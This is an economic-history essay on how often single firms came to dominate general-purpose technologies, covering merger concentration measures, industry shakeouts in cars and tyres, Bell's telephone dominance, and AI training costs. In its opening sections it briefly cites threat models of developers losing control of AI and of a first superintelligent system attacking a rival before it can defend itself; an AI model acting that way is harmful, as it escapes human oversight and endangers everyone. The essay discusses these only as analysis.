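# Historical Base Rates for Winner-Take-All Outcomes in General-Purpose Technologies, and What They Imply for AI

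## What counts as winner-take-all

A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. A winner-take-all market is one that a single firm captures and holds for years. Economic history contains evidence on how often a single firm or country came to control a general-purpose technology, and on why this happened in some cases but not others.

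The question matters for AI because many people in government and industry already assume that the winner will take all. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes both statements and argues that a race on these terms is dangerous because the United States might lose it, fear of a shift in power could start a war, and hurried developers could lose control of what they build. The paper also reports doubts about how much the winner would gain. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures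 could protect a state's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent, and other analysts think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

Racing in AI makes more sense if the leaders in past general-purpose technologies usually kept their lead than if rivals usually caught up. But "winning" has several meanings in this debate, and the historical evidence is much better for some than for others.

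### General-purpose technologies

The usual test for a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, and Jovanovic and Rousseau applied it to American data in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005). The technology should spread to most sectors, keep improving and so keep lowering costs for its users, and make it easier to invent and produce new products or processes.

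Electricity is Jovanovic and Rousseau's main example. Edison invented the incandescent bulb in 1879, and a large central power station was running at Pearl Street in New York by 1882. But they start the electric era in 1894, when electricity first supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. Adoption was very rapid between 1899 and 1919 and levelled off around 1929. Sectors adopted electricity more or less together, so they judge it more pervasive than information technology, which some industries took up quickly and others hardly used until after 1985.

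Electricity meets the other two criteria less well than computing does. Its price fell, but the price of information technology has fallen at least 100 times faster. Patents and trademarks rose during electrification, but much more steeply in the computer era. Still, electricity did change how factories worked. Textile mills first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the rest of the machinery, including the shafts that the engine had turned. After about 1915, large central power grids and machines with their own motors became common, and measured productivity began to climb.

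Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each of the three characteristics to some degree. There is therefore no natural cutoff for what counts as a general-purpose technology, and anyone counting cases has to choose one. Economists often include steam, electricity, internal combustion and information technology.

The criteria also cover only how people use a technology, not who sells it. Electricity would have met all three whether one company or a thousand had generated the power. It also spans several markets. Lamps, generators, motors and power each have their own producers and customers, and a firm can dominate one of these markets without competing in another. A winner can therefore be identified only within a particular market.

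### Measuring concentration

A firm's market share is its percentage of the sales in a market. To describe a whole market in one number, economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which they get by squaring every firm's percentage share and adding up the squares. An example on the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page has four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

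30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms more weight than their market shares alone would. In the example, the two larger firms hold 60% of the market but account for 69% of the index.

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. If a market has N equal firms, each holds 100/N percent, and the index is N × (100/N)², or 10,000/N. The example's score of 2,600 is equivalent to 10,000/2,600, or about 3.8 equal firms, so its four unequal firms make the market slightly more concentrated than four equal ones would. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, credits Adelman with proposing this reading of the index in 1969.

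*Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines shared by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) classifies a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five equal firms exceed that threshold with an HHI of 2,000, while six fall below it with 1,667. If a merger leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that the merger harms competition unless the companies show otherwise. A merger between firms with market shares of a% and b% raises the HHI by 2ab, so a firm with 20% of the market that buys one with 5% adds 200 points.

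The threshold has moved twice. The Justice Department set it at 1,800 in 1982. In 2010 the agencies raised it to 2,500 and presumed harm only if the merger also added more than 200 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In 2023 they lowered it back to 1,800, with an increase of more than 100 points. A market of five equal firms, which scores 2,000, was therefore below the threshold in 2022 and above it in 2024, even if the market itself had not changed. The 2023 version has survived a change of administration, and in *Merger Guidelines*, Ferguson (2025), the FTC's new chairman, told staff that it remained in effect. The agency now relies on it to assess mergers that involve AI, according to *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026).

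The HHI does not reliably identify winners, though. A market split evenly between two firms has an HHI of 5,000, slightly higher than that of a market where one firm has 70% and its many rivals are tiny (a little over 4,900), yet only the second market has a winner. Finding a winner therefore requires looking directly at the largest firm's share.

### A cut-off for winner-take-all

For counting historical cases, a market is winner-take-all when one firm holds at least 70% of a defined market for at least ten years.

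Seventy percent is a high threshold. Under the merger guidelines, the agencies presume harm when a merged firm has more than 30% of a market and the merger adds more than 100 points to the HHI. They equate monopoly power with a share above 50%, according to the National Law Review. Merger officials need an early warning because they want to step in before a firm has won, but a count of historical outcomes needs cases in which the winner is hard to dispute. A firm with 70% of a market is more than twice the size of all its rivals combined. It alone contributes 4,900 points to the HHI, so the market is at least about as concentrated as one split between two equal firms.

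The ten-year condition removes a different kind of false positive, a product that has a large market share only because competitors have not had time to enter. Every inventor of a new product has 100% of the market on the day of the first sale.

Both thresholds are still judgment calls. A firm with a 65% market share for thirty years fails the test, while one with 71% for eleven years passes, though the first is arguably the more impressive monopoly. Lowering the share threshold to 50% would add cases, and raising it to 90% would remove some. The Supreme Court faced the same problem in a 1963 bank merger case, when it declined to name the smallest share that would threaten undue concentration and said only that 30% was enough.

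How the market is defined probably matters more than either number. A company that supplies all the power in one city holds 100% of that city's market and perhaps 1% of the country's. Akimitsu cites Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 while it fell locally. Benkard and colleagues, who defined product markets narrowly, as antitrust lawyers do, found that the median HHI declined between 1994 and 2019. AI leaves as much room for disagreement, since Akimitsu's scores range from about 1,150 for the use of frontier models to 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

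A high share is also weaker evidence of market power than it looks. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market can become more concentrated simply because an efficient firm is winning customers. If a dominant firm would lose those customers as soon as it raised prices, it has a large share but little market power. The 70% test therefore identifies firms that won but doesn't measure how much power they have.

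### Dominating a market, a technology or the world

"Winning AI" may mean that one firm will dominate a market, that one country will dominate the technology, or that one actor will be able to overrule everyone else on earth. These claims rest on different arguments, and much confusion comes from moving from claims about market share to claims about world power without noticing the difference.

A firm with 70% of a market, or even a monopoly, still operates under laws that someone else writes and enforces. For example, a single company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, but governments use export controls to decide which countries may buy them.

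A country can dominate a technology without any one of its firms dominating, if many of them compete and together supply most of the world. A country can also gain more from a technology than the country that developed it first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) raises the possibility that the advantage from AGI will come from spreading it through an economy rather than from leading its development. If AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading developer would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

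An actor that could overrule everyone is commonly said to have a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The lead is relative to what others have, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today (Pablo, *Decisive strategic advantage*, Effective Altruism Forum). *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the actor must be able to sustain its position indefinitely, and describes the technical possibility of such an advantage as "deeply uncertain".

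A state that can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation is hard to overrule, whatever its share of the AI market, so a decisive military advantage would require some way to undermine that threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two cases on this basis. Under "subnuclear dominance," a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly," which is military rather than commercial, would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will.

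The world that results may be unipolar, with one actor so far ahead in AI that the others together cannot check it, or multipolar, with several actors whose AI is strong enough to check one another. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) calls a world unipolar only if the leading actor could act with confident impunity even if the rest of the world united against it. By that standard, human civilisation has always been multipolar. Even the United States after the Cold War does not qualify, though few countries have led in as many technologies at once, because other nations and corporations kept enough power to check its government.

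Researchers differ in what they count. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AI systems, and call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligent system shapes the future. In their model, this depends largely on whether the first such system can attack before the second has prepared a defence. Market share is not a factor. Bostrom uses a different term, singleton, for a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. He explains in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that many people could share in directing a singleton, so one can exist without any single firm or country having won.

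### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm took the market in three of twelve general-purpose technologies. The base rate is then 25%, and a forecaster might start from that figure for AI and adjust it. But if all three winners sold technologies that connect users to one another, as the telephone does, and only four of the twelve technologies were of this kind, the base rate for that narrower class is 75%. Both figures are correct, and the choice between them depends on which past technologies AI most resembles.

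World domination is a harder case. If Bales is right that no actor has ever dominated the world, the base rate is zero in every reference class. But no past actor had AI that could do most of the work of its scientists and soldiers, so a forecaster who starts from zero still has to decide how far the past cases apply.

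## Economies of scale and industry shakeouts

Which past technologies AI most resembles depends partly on what made their markets concentrate. The most familiar cause is the cost of production. A firm has economies of scale when its average cost falls as its output rises, usually because it pays some costs only once, however much it sells. If F is the fixed cost, Q is the number of units sold and c is the cost of making one more unit, then:

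average cost = F/Q + c

Suppose two firms each pay $100 million a year for a factory, plus $10 in materials and labour for every unit. One sells 10 million units a year and the other sells 2 million.

Larger firm: $100 million / 10 million + $10 = $20 per unit

Smaller firm: $100 million / 2 million + $10 = $60 per unit

At any price between $20 and $60, the larger firm makes a profit and the smaller one loses money. The smaller firm needs more customers to bring its cost down, but it has to win them from a rival that can afford to charge less.

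The advantage shrinks as firms grow, though. Doubling output from 10 million to 20 million units cuts the average cost from $20 to $15, but the next doubling saves only $2.50 and the one after that $1.25. If a market has room for several firms that sell 40 million units each, a fixed cost of this size won't drive any of them out. So fixed costs alone don't explain why some industries went from hundreds of producers to a handful while sales boomed.

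### Why larger firms pull ahead

Steven Klepper, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the missing factor was innovation. Suppose an improvement to the production line costs $5 million to develop and saves $1 on every unit. It would save the larger firm $10 million in a year and the smaller one $2 million, so only the larger firm develops it. That firm's costs fall, it grows, and the next improvement is worth even more to it.

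Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, writes a firm's cost per unit in a given period as:

cost per unit = c − a × g(r) + ε

Here c is a cost that all firms share, r is what the firm spends on research and development (R&D), and a measures how productive that R&D is. The function g turns spending into savings, with diminishing returns. The last term, ε, stands for bad luck, such as a shortage of capital or a spell of lax management. A firm that makes q units saves a × g(r) × q in total, so it should keep raising its R&D spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar:

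a × g′(r) × q = 1

If q is larger, g′(r) must be smaller, so with diminishing returns r must be larger. For example, if savings per unit grow with the square root of R&D spending, a firm five times the size of its rival spends 25 times as much on R&D and saves five times as much per unit.

In Klepper's model, rivals can copy every innovation for free after one period, but the larger firm still has the higher margin in every period. Firms with higher margins can afford to expand faster, and their expansion pushes the price down. At first, the price is high enough for even mediocre firms to enter. Later, only capable firms can enter, and eventually even the most capable newcomer can't make a profit because every newcomer starts small. From then on the number of firms can only fall, a decline economists call a shakeout, and the latest and least capable entrants tend to leave first.

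Klepper holds demand fixed, whereas John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, studied what happens as a market grows. In a simple textbook model, N identical firms share a market in which customers spend S in total, and each firm earns S/N² before fixed costs. Firms enter until those earnings just cover each firm's fixed cost F, which gives N = √(S/F). If F is $1 million, a $100 million market supports 10 firms and a $400 million market supports 20, so growth makes the market less concentrated.

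Firms may instead win customers by outspending one another on R&D or advertising. A larger market makes that spending more worthwhile, so each firm's fixed cost, F, rises along with total sales, S. If F is always 4% of S, then the number of firms is N = √(1/0.04) = 5, whether customers spend $100 million or $100 billion. Sutton concluded that concentration need not fall as a market grows when firms compete in this way. He called the spending an endogenous sunk cost because firms choose how much to spend and can't get it back.

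Tong (2007), in *Explaining the Shakeout Process*, used Sutton's idea to explain shakeouts. In this account, firms enter a new market on equal terms. An innovation then arrives, and each firm must either pay to improve its product or leave. Some leave because, if every firm paid, some would never recover the money.

### What the product histories show

The evidence for shakeouts begins with a 1982 study in which Michael Gort and Klepper followed 46 new products, from nylon to computers, and divided the life of each market into five stages. Typically, the number of producers rose and then fell, while prices dropped and output grew. In *Evolutionary trends of industry variables* (1998), Agarwal checked the result with new data by counting the producers of 33 products in the *Thomas Register*, a directory of American manufacturers, up to 1991. Thirty-one came from the original study, and she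 added contact lenses and video cassette recorders.

She found that the number of firms rose and then fell in 25 of the 33 cases. In most of the others, including heat pumps and both of the new products, the number had not yet peaked when her data ended. Her count doesn't measure market shares, so a market with 20 surviving producers might be dominated by one of them or split equally among them.

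The timing of shakeouts varied widely. *Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006) compared eight of the Gort and Klepper products for which prices were available. The shakeout in penicillin began seven years after its launch, and the price had been falling by about 57% a year. The shakeout in zippers began after 63 years, with prices falling by about 4% a year. Jovanovic and Tse argue that faster progress brings earlier shakeouts because firms tend to leave when their machines need replacing, and machines go out of date sooner when technology improves quickly. Eight products are too few to prove much, and electric shavers had an early shakeout despite slow progress. If the pattern holds, though, a technology that improves as fast as AI should have its shakeout early.

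*Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) is a detailed study of four American industries that had severe shakeouts: cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. Klepper's later work gives figures for three of them.

| Industry | Peak number of producers | Later number | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 (1909) | 9 (1941) | General Motors, Ford, Chrysler |
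| Tyres | 278 (1922) | 49 (1950) | Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone, U.S. Rubber |
| Televisions | 105 | 21 | RCA, Zenith, GE |

Klepper's *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries* shows that early entrants were far more likely than late ones to become industry leaders. In tyres, 11 of the 105 firms that entered between 1901 and 1911 became leaders, compared with 5 of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925. In televisions, 7 of the 72 firms that entered between 1946 and 1948 became leaders, compared with 1 of the next 84.

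Klepper and Simons concluded that no single invention set off these shakeouts. Technology advanced steadily, and early entrants made most of the advances. According to AcaWiki's *Technological extinctions of industrial firms*, a summary of the study, the industry leaders dominated innovation in all four cases, though none of the theories that Klepper and Simons tested predicted every pattern in the data. They picked the four industries because the shakeouts there were so sharp, so Agarwal's broader sample is better for estimating how often shakeouts happen.

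### The American car industry

Klepper's study of cars covers all 725 firms on a published list of American makes, which entered between 1895 and 1966. Entry peaked in 1907, when 82 firms started, and the number of producers peaked in 1909. About 15 firms entered each year from 1911 to 1922, but only 15 entered in total from 1923 to 1966.

Meanwhile, the leaders' share of output grew.

| Period | Leading firms | Combined share of US output |
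|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Ford, General Motors | 38% |
| 1920s | Ford, General Motors | over 60% |
| After 1930 | General Motors, Ford, Chrysler | over 80% |

Ford, General Motors and Chrysler all had early roots. Ford entered in 1903. General Motors came out of a 1908 merger of several firms, the most important of which had entered between 1901 and 1903. Chrysler appeared only in 1924, but Walter Chrysler built it by reorganising a company that dated back to 1904.

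Early and late entrants failed at similar rates for about their first seven years, after which early entrants survived better. At age 15, a firm that had entered by 1904 was 76% less likely to leave the industry in a given year than one that had entered in 1910 or later, and at age 25 it was 90% less likely. This supports Klepper's theory over its rivals, because if one invention or one popular design had caused the shakeout, an early start should have helped firms most when they were young and less as they aged.

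Survival depended on experience as well as early entry. Firms with experience in a related business, such as carriages or engines, survived longer than beginners who entered at the same time. So did many spinoffs, Klepper's term for firms founded by former employees of successful car makers. Four Detroit companies (Olds, Buick, Cadillac and Ford) produced 22 spinoffs, and those firms produced 19 more. General Motors later bought one of the spinoffs, Chevrolet, and used it to overtake Ford as the industry leader.

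### A rival explanation for tyres

The tyre industry had an even more abrupt shakeout. In 1917 it had 157 producers, and 249 more entered over the next five years. More than 56% of the newcomers lasted less than five years. By 1929 only 122 producers remained, although output had grown strongly.

Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, attribute the shakeout in tyre manufacturing to a single machine, the Banbury mixer, which a supplier patented in 1916 for mixing rubber with chemicals. In their account, the mixer raised the size at which a tyre maker was most efficient. Firms that learned to use the new technology expanded, the price of tyres fell, and firms that failed to learn had to leave the industry. Jovanovic and MacDonald also considered growth in car sales as an alternative explanation, but it didn't seem to fit.

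In *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, Buenstorf and Klepper used 12,610 American tyre patents to test whether mastering the Banbury mixer separated the surviving tyre makers from the rest. If it had, tyre makers should have patented improvements related to the mixer. Only 17 patents mentioned it by name, and Banbury was the inventor on 15 of them. The mixer's supplier also helped customers adapt it to their factories.

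Buenstorf and Klepper think another innovation, the cord tyre, mattered more. It used parallel threads instead of cross-woven cotton, so it lasted longer and burst less often. Cord tyres rose from 10% of sales in 1917 to nearly all of them by 1925. Buenstorf and Klepper found 152 patents that mentioned the cord tyre, 65 of them held by tyre makers. Among 162 firms operating in 1920, those that made cord tyres were 52% less likely to leave the industry in a given year.

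The patent test isn't decisive. A machine that a supplier sells ready to use can raise the efficient size of a factory without any tyre maker patenting anything, and Klepper was testing a rival to his own theory. But Jovanovic and MacDonald's theory has more trouble explaining why the five largest tyre makers were out-innovating everyone else well before the mixer arrived in 1916. Between 1901 and 1910 those five received 77% of the patents that went to tyre firms, when they had about 54% of the market.

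The disagreement matters for forecasting. If Jovanovic and MacDonald are right, a shakeout needs a breakthrough that many firms fail to master, and such breakthroughs are hard to predict. If Klepper is right, ordinary progress is enough to cause one, as long as larger firms gain more from it.

### Why these shakeouts left several firms

The shakeouts in cars, tyres and televisions ended in oligopoly, with a few firms dominating each market. The four largest tyre makers together held 79% of their market in 1931, and the three car makers passed 80% of theirs. No single car or tyre maker reached the 70% threshold for winner-take-all.

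Klepper's theory doesn't imply a single winner. Two firms that enter together with equally productive R&D stay the same size unless one has bad luck. A larger firm's lead is also limited, because each further dollar of R&D saves less than the last and rivals soon copy its discoveries. Sutton's argument implies a minimum level of concentration, but not that the market must shrink to one firm. The market in the example above supported five.

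Leading firms also made mistakes. Goodrich led the early tyre industry, then lost ground to its main rivals in the 1910s. U.S. Rubber had severe management problems when it tried to centralise its tyre businesses, and its market share fell from 11.3% in 1917 to 6.6% in 1929. In both cases, other large firms were ready to take the customers. To become a monopoly, one firm would have had to avoid such mistakes for decades while all of its large rivals made them.

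The laser industry avoided a shakeout for much longer, with the number of American producers rising for about 35 years. Klepper and Peter Thompson explained this by the variety of lasers. Different kinds served different customers, in separate parts of the market that economists call submarkets, so a firm that cut the cost of one kind gained no advantage in the others. This protection ended when a new type of laser began to replace several older ones, and the number of producers fell by half within ten years.

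Cord tyres followed a similar pattern. They started as a specialised product, mainly for trucks, and allowed new firms to enter. Then they took over the whole market, and the largest tyre makers were better placed to pay for the next round of improvements.

A shakeout also concentrates only the market in which the firms compete, so an oligopoly that looked secure in the 1950s could still lose to foreign producers. Klepper notes that the American car, tyre and television industries all declined after new firms had stopped entering, and he partly blames the surviving firms' limited vision.

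### Training costs and serving costs in AI

Beraja and Buera (2026) describe a common life cycle in innovative industries, in which a shakeout and then concentration follow heavy entry. Digital industries seem to follow the same course, and they note that several concentrated rapidly as they matured.

Training a foundation model, a large AI model that can be adapted to many uses, is an unusually large fixed cost. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) estimated that Google DeepMind's Gemini cost about $630 million to train, compared with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Serving a trained model to customers cost far less. OpenAI charged $0.03 to generate a thousand tokens, which are short pieces of text, and this was probably close to its own cost.

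Combining the two companies' figures gives a rough idea of the economies of scale. A developer that spends $630 million on training and serves 21 trillion tokens pays $0.03 per thousand tokens for training and another $0.03 for serving, or $0.06 in all. One that spends the same on training but serves a tenth as many tokens pays $0.30 per thousand for training and $0.33 in all, five and a half times as much.

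Vipra and Korinek expected this to get worse for small developers. Spending on computing power for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year, and if the trend continued, a company might spend more than $1 trillion on a single model before 2030. One model can also do many jobs, from checking code to planning holidays, so a developer can spread the cost of training across industries. They predicted a two-tier market, in which a few well-funded firms would have some market power at the frontier and many firms would compete fiercely behind it.

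Vipra and Korinek also reported that in early 2024 OpenAI and Google were charging prices that barely covered the cost of serving their models, and that Meta was giving its models away. They wrote that there would be little reason for concern if competition stayed that fierce, but they doubted it would as costs rose.

By late 2026 their spending forecast looked right. West (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft on data centres was $130.65 billion in the first quarter, 71% more than a year earlier. The four companies expected to spend about $700 billion over the year, an amount few others could match.

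But OpenAI, the first mover, did not take over the market. In 2023, ChatGPT and Microsoft's products, which used OpenAI's models, took 69% of spending on generative AI. Anthropic's share was too small to be listed separately, and its best model scored below those of Mistral and Inflection on a standard test of knowledge. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked an Anthropic model first and an OpenAI model second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

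One reason is that a developer with few customers can still pay a large fixed cost if investors provide the money. Alphabet and Amazon both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Another reason is that a spinoff can begin with its parent's expertise, as the best car spinoffs in Detroit did. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, is a spinoff in Klepper's sense and began with expertise from OpenAI.

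The balance between training and serving costs may also be changing. If each job needed ten times as much computing to serve, the larger developer in the example above would pay $0.33 and the smaller one $0.60 for the same work, less than double. AI agents that work on a task for hours raise the cost of serving each job. The data centre figures include computing power for both training and serving, so they overstate the fixed cost that keeps small developers out. Klepper's argument would still apply, because a developer with more customers gains more from any research that makes serving cheaper.

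### What a crash would do

In Klepper's theory, firms can disappear while the industry thrives. A financial crash can produce the same result faster. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railway-style bust in AI could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railways had three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Construction spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Then the banker Jay Cooke's firm failed in 1873. More than 100 railways went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*). By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railway mileage, according to Princeton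 CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. A Brookings paper cited by Tiarsmith finds that the AI build-out is larger than the railway boom as a share of the economy.

The average-cost formula helps explain why a bust favours buyers with cash. If the smaller firm in the first example went bankrupt and someone bought its factory for a fifth of the original cost, the new owner would pay $20 million a year for it and could make each unit for $20 instead of $60. Anyone who had paid full price for a factory of that size would struggle to compete. The buyer could be a newcomer, but established firms are usually the ones with money to spend in a crash.

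In AI those would probably be the large technology companies. Fortune notes that until recently investors took comfort that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were funding much of the boom from profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic relied on raising capital. A crash that cut off outside money would therefore hit two of the leading developers hardest, and some of the companies best able to buy them already own stakes in them. The large companies are exposed too. West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that they will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash.

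Share prices have already fallen. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). Such a fall makes it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares, but it is much less severe than the bankruptcies of 1873.

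Even a crash on that scale might not produce a single winner. If the seven railway groups had been equal in size, they would have added only about 635 points to a national HHI, far below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. But many towns had only one railway, so shippers there faced a monopoly. Something similar could happen in AI if several developers survived a bust but switching was so hard that each customer could practically use only one of them.

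## Network effects and switching costs

Economies of scale give a large firm lower costs. In some markets a large firm also has a better product, simply because more people use it. A telephone that reaches ten thousand people is more useful than an identical one that reaches a hundred. Economists call this a network effect, and a simple way to write what a user gains from joining a network is:

net benefit = a + b × n − p

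The stand-alone value, a, is what the product would be worth if nobody else used it. The number of other users is n, the value each of them adds is b, and the price is p. The stand-alone value is close to zero for a telephone but is most of the value of a word processor.

### How a market tips

Suppose a town has 10,000 customers and two telephone-like networks that don't connect. Each network charges $15 a month. A customer values either one at $10 a month before counting other users, plus half a cent a month for every other user on the same network. Network A has 6,000 customers and network B has 4,000.

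Network A: $10 + 0.005 × 6,000 − $15 = $25

Network B: $10 + 0.005 × 4,000 − $15 = $15

Each newcomer who chooses A makes A more attractive to the next. Once A has 8,000 customers and B has 2,000, A's advantage has grown from $10 to $30 a month. If A ends up with everyone, its customers each gain $45 a month, and to win them back one at a time, B would have to give its service away and also pay each of them $35 a month. Economists say that such a market has tipped, and it can tip toward the worse product. If B's stand-alone value had been $18 instead of $10, newcomers would still have chosen A at the start, because they would have gained $25 a month from A and $23 from B.

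Interconnection removes the problem. If A and B have to carry each other's calls, customers of either can reach all 10,000 people, each network is worth $45, and the companies have to compete on price and quality.

Customers can also prevent tipping by joining both networks, which economists call multihoming. When B has 4,000 users, an A customer can pay $15 a month to add B and reach 4,000 more people, which is worth $20 a month. When B has only 2,000 users, the second subscription is worth $10, so it isn't worth buying. But a shop might value each extra person more than a household does, and if the shops keep both subscriptions, a household on B can still reach them.

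Unlike network effects, switching costs tie a customer to a supplier whether or not anyone else uses it. If moving to a rival costs $200 in lost time and files, a customer who would gain $10 a month by moving needs 20 months to recover the cost. Switching costs protect a leader best once growth has slowed, because new customers don't face them. In a market that doubles every year, a rival can grow quickly without taking any customers from the leader.

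### Competition in American telephones

Bell's two main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894. On January 1, 1894, the Bell System (AT&T and the local companies it controlled) operated 89% of the country's 266,000 telephones, according to *early U.S. telephone competition*, a Purple Motes blog post based on AT&T's statistics. By January 1908, Bell operated only half of the country's 6.1 million telephones, even though the formula seems to give a newcomer no chance against a lead as large as Bell's in 1894.

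One reason is that subscribers value connections to some users more than others. Mueller's telephone history *Universal Service* (1997) reports that about 95% of calls went to places within fifty miles, while Bell had concentrated on big cities and the long-distance lines between them. Bell's 500 subscribers in Quincy, Illinois, could call Springfield, 102 miles away, but no other town in their own county. Independent companies wired those neighbouring towns and ran a cable under the Mississippi to reach towns on the Missouri side. When an independent exchange opened in Quincy in 1906, the surrounding countryside was already on its network.

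Competing telephone systems spread across the Midwest, and by 1904 about 60% of places with more than 5,000 people had two. Subscribers to one system couldn't call subscribers to the other, so both companies raced to sign up farms, homes and small towns. Prices fell, and Bell's revenue per telephone dropped by about half after inflation. In Indianapolis, Bell had only 2,286 subscribers in 1898, when the city approved a competitor. By 1906 the competitor had 9,354 and Bell had 7,670, so customers of either company could reach more than three times as many subscribers as Bell's customers could in 1898.

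Bell refused to connect with its direct competitors, and its managers understood that connection would help them. In 1907 a Bell company opposed a Missouri bill that would have forced connection. It argued that connecting an exchange with 6,000 subscribers to a rival's with about 1,000 would multiply the "access value" of the rival's exchange by seven, at no cost to the rival. Many independent telephone companies opposed forced connection too, because they hoped to win the whole market themselves.

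After Theodore Vail became president of AT&T in 1907, he still kept most direct competitors off Bell's lines, but he made it much easier for independents in towns without a Bell exchange to connect. The number of independent telephones linked to Bell rose from about 300,000 at the start of 1907 to 1.2 million two years later. Each independent that joined extended Bell's network without Bell having to build anything. Some broke exclusive contracts with Bell's rivals to join. Bell also cut long-distance rates in selected Ohio cities in 1909. Its traffic there rose by 53% while its revenue fell by only 12%, and its main long-distance rival in the state lost a large part of its business.

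AT&T had been buying competitors, and by 1913 it faced a federal antitrust suit and a campaign to nationalise its long-distance lines. On December 19, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the attorney general with three promises, now known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independent ones connect to its long-distance lines.

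The connection offer was almost no use to the independents. It covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart and added ten cents to the price of every call, and Bell's customers couldn't call the independents' customers in return. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent used it. The ban on purchases had more effect, since it suspended hundreds of negotiations and left Bell and an independent competing in 1,234 communities.

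But many customers had grown tired of having two systems. In Portland, Oregon, 7,000 subscribers paid for both in 1913. A hotel there had the independent company's telephones in its 400 rooms, and guests had to walk to the lobby or a hallway to call anyone on Bell. State regulators generally preferred one regulated company, and voters often backed mergers. From 1917 the Justice Department let Bell buy an independent company if Bell sold the same number of telephones elsewhere, so companies swapped territories until each had its own.

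In 1921 Congress dropped the restriction and authorized the Interstate Commerce Commission to approve mergers. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* reports that the commission approved 271 of 274 requests by 1934. Bell's share of telephones rose from 64% in 1921 to 83% in 1939. Bell kept roughly that share until the government broke it up in 1984, so it easily passes the test for winner-take-all.

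### Why Bell won

Network effects alone don't explain the history of the telephone market well. Bell's lead over the independents was largest in the 1890s, when nobody could call across networks. If network effects had been strong enough to decide the market, Bell should have beaten the independents then, but it lost share for more than a decade.

In *Competition in a Network Industry* (1994), the economist David Gabel argues that Bell regained its dominance through a predatory response to new competitors, which worked because regulation and imperfect capital markets kept them from entering every market at once. Some of Mueller's evidence fits this. New York, Boston, Milwaukee and Denver each authorised a competitor to Bell that then failed to raise the money to build, so the independents had no exchange in New York, the country's largest city. Other independents had promised prices that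 didn't cover the cost of replacing their equipment. One in Baltimore charged less than half of Bell's rates and was insolvent within three years.

Mueller gives more weight to politics. Large independents survived in Buffalo, Los Angeles, Kansas City and elsewhere after 1913. Governments had the legal power to stop Bell from absorbing them but mostly chose not to, because users wanted to be able to call everyone. Network effects mattered most in building public support for a monopoly, because they made divided service a nuisance.

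The final rise, from 64% to 83%, was probably due more to acquisitions. By 1921 most of the remaining independents no longer competed with Bell in the same town, so their customers had little reason or opportunity to switch. Without the later acquisitions, Bell might have stayed below the 70% threshold, although it would still have had a monopoly in most of the cities it served.

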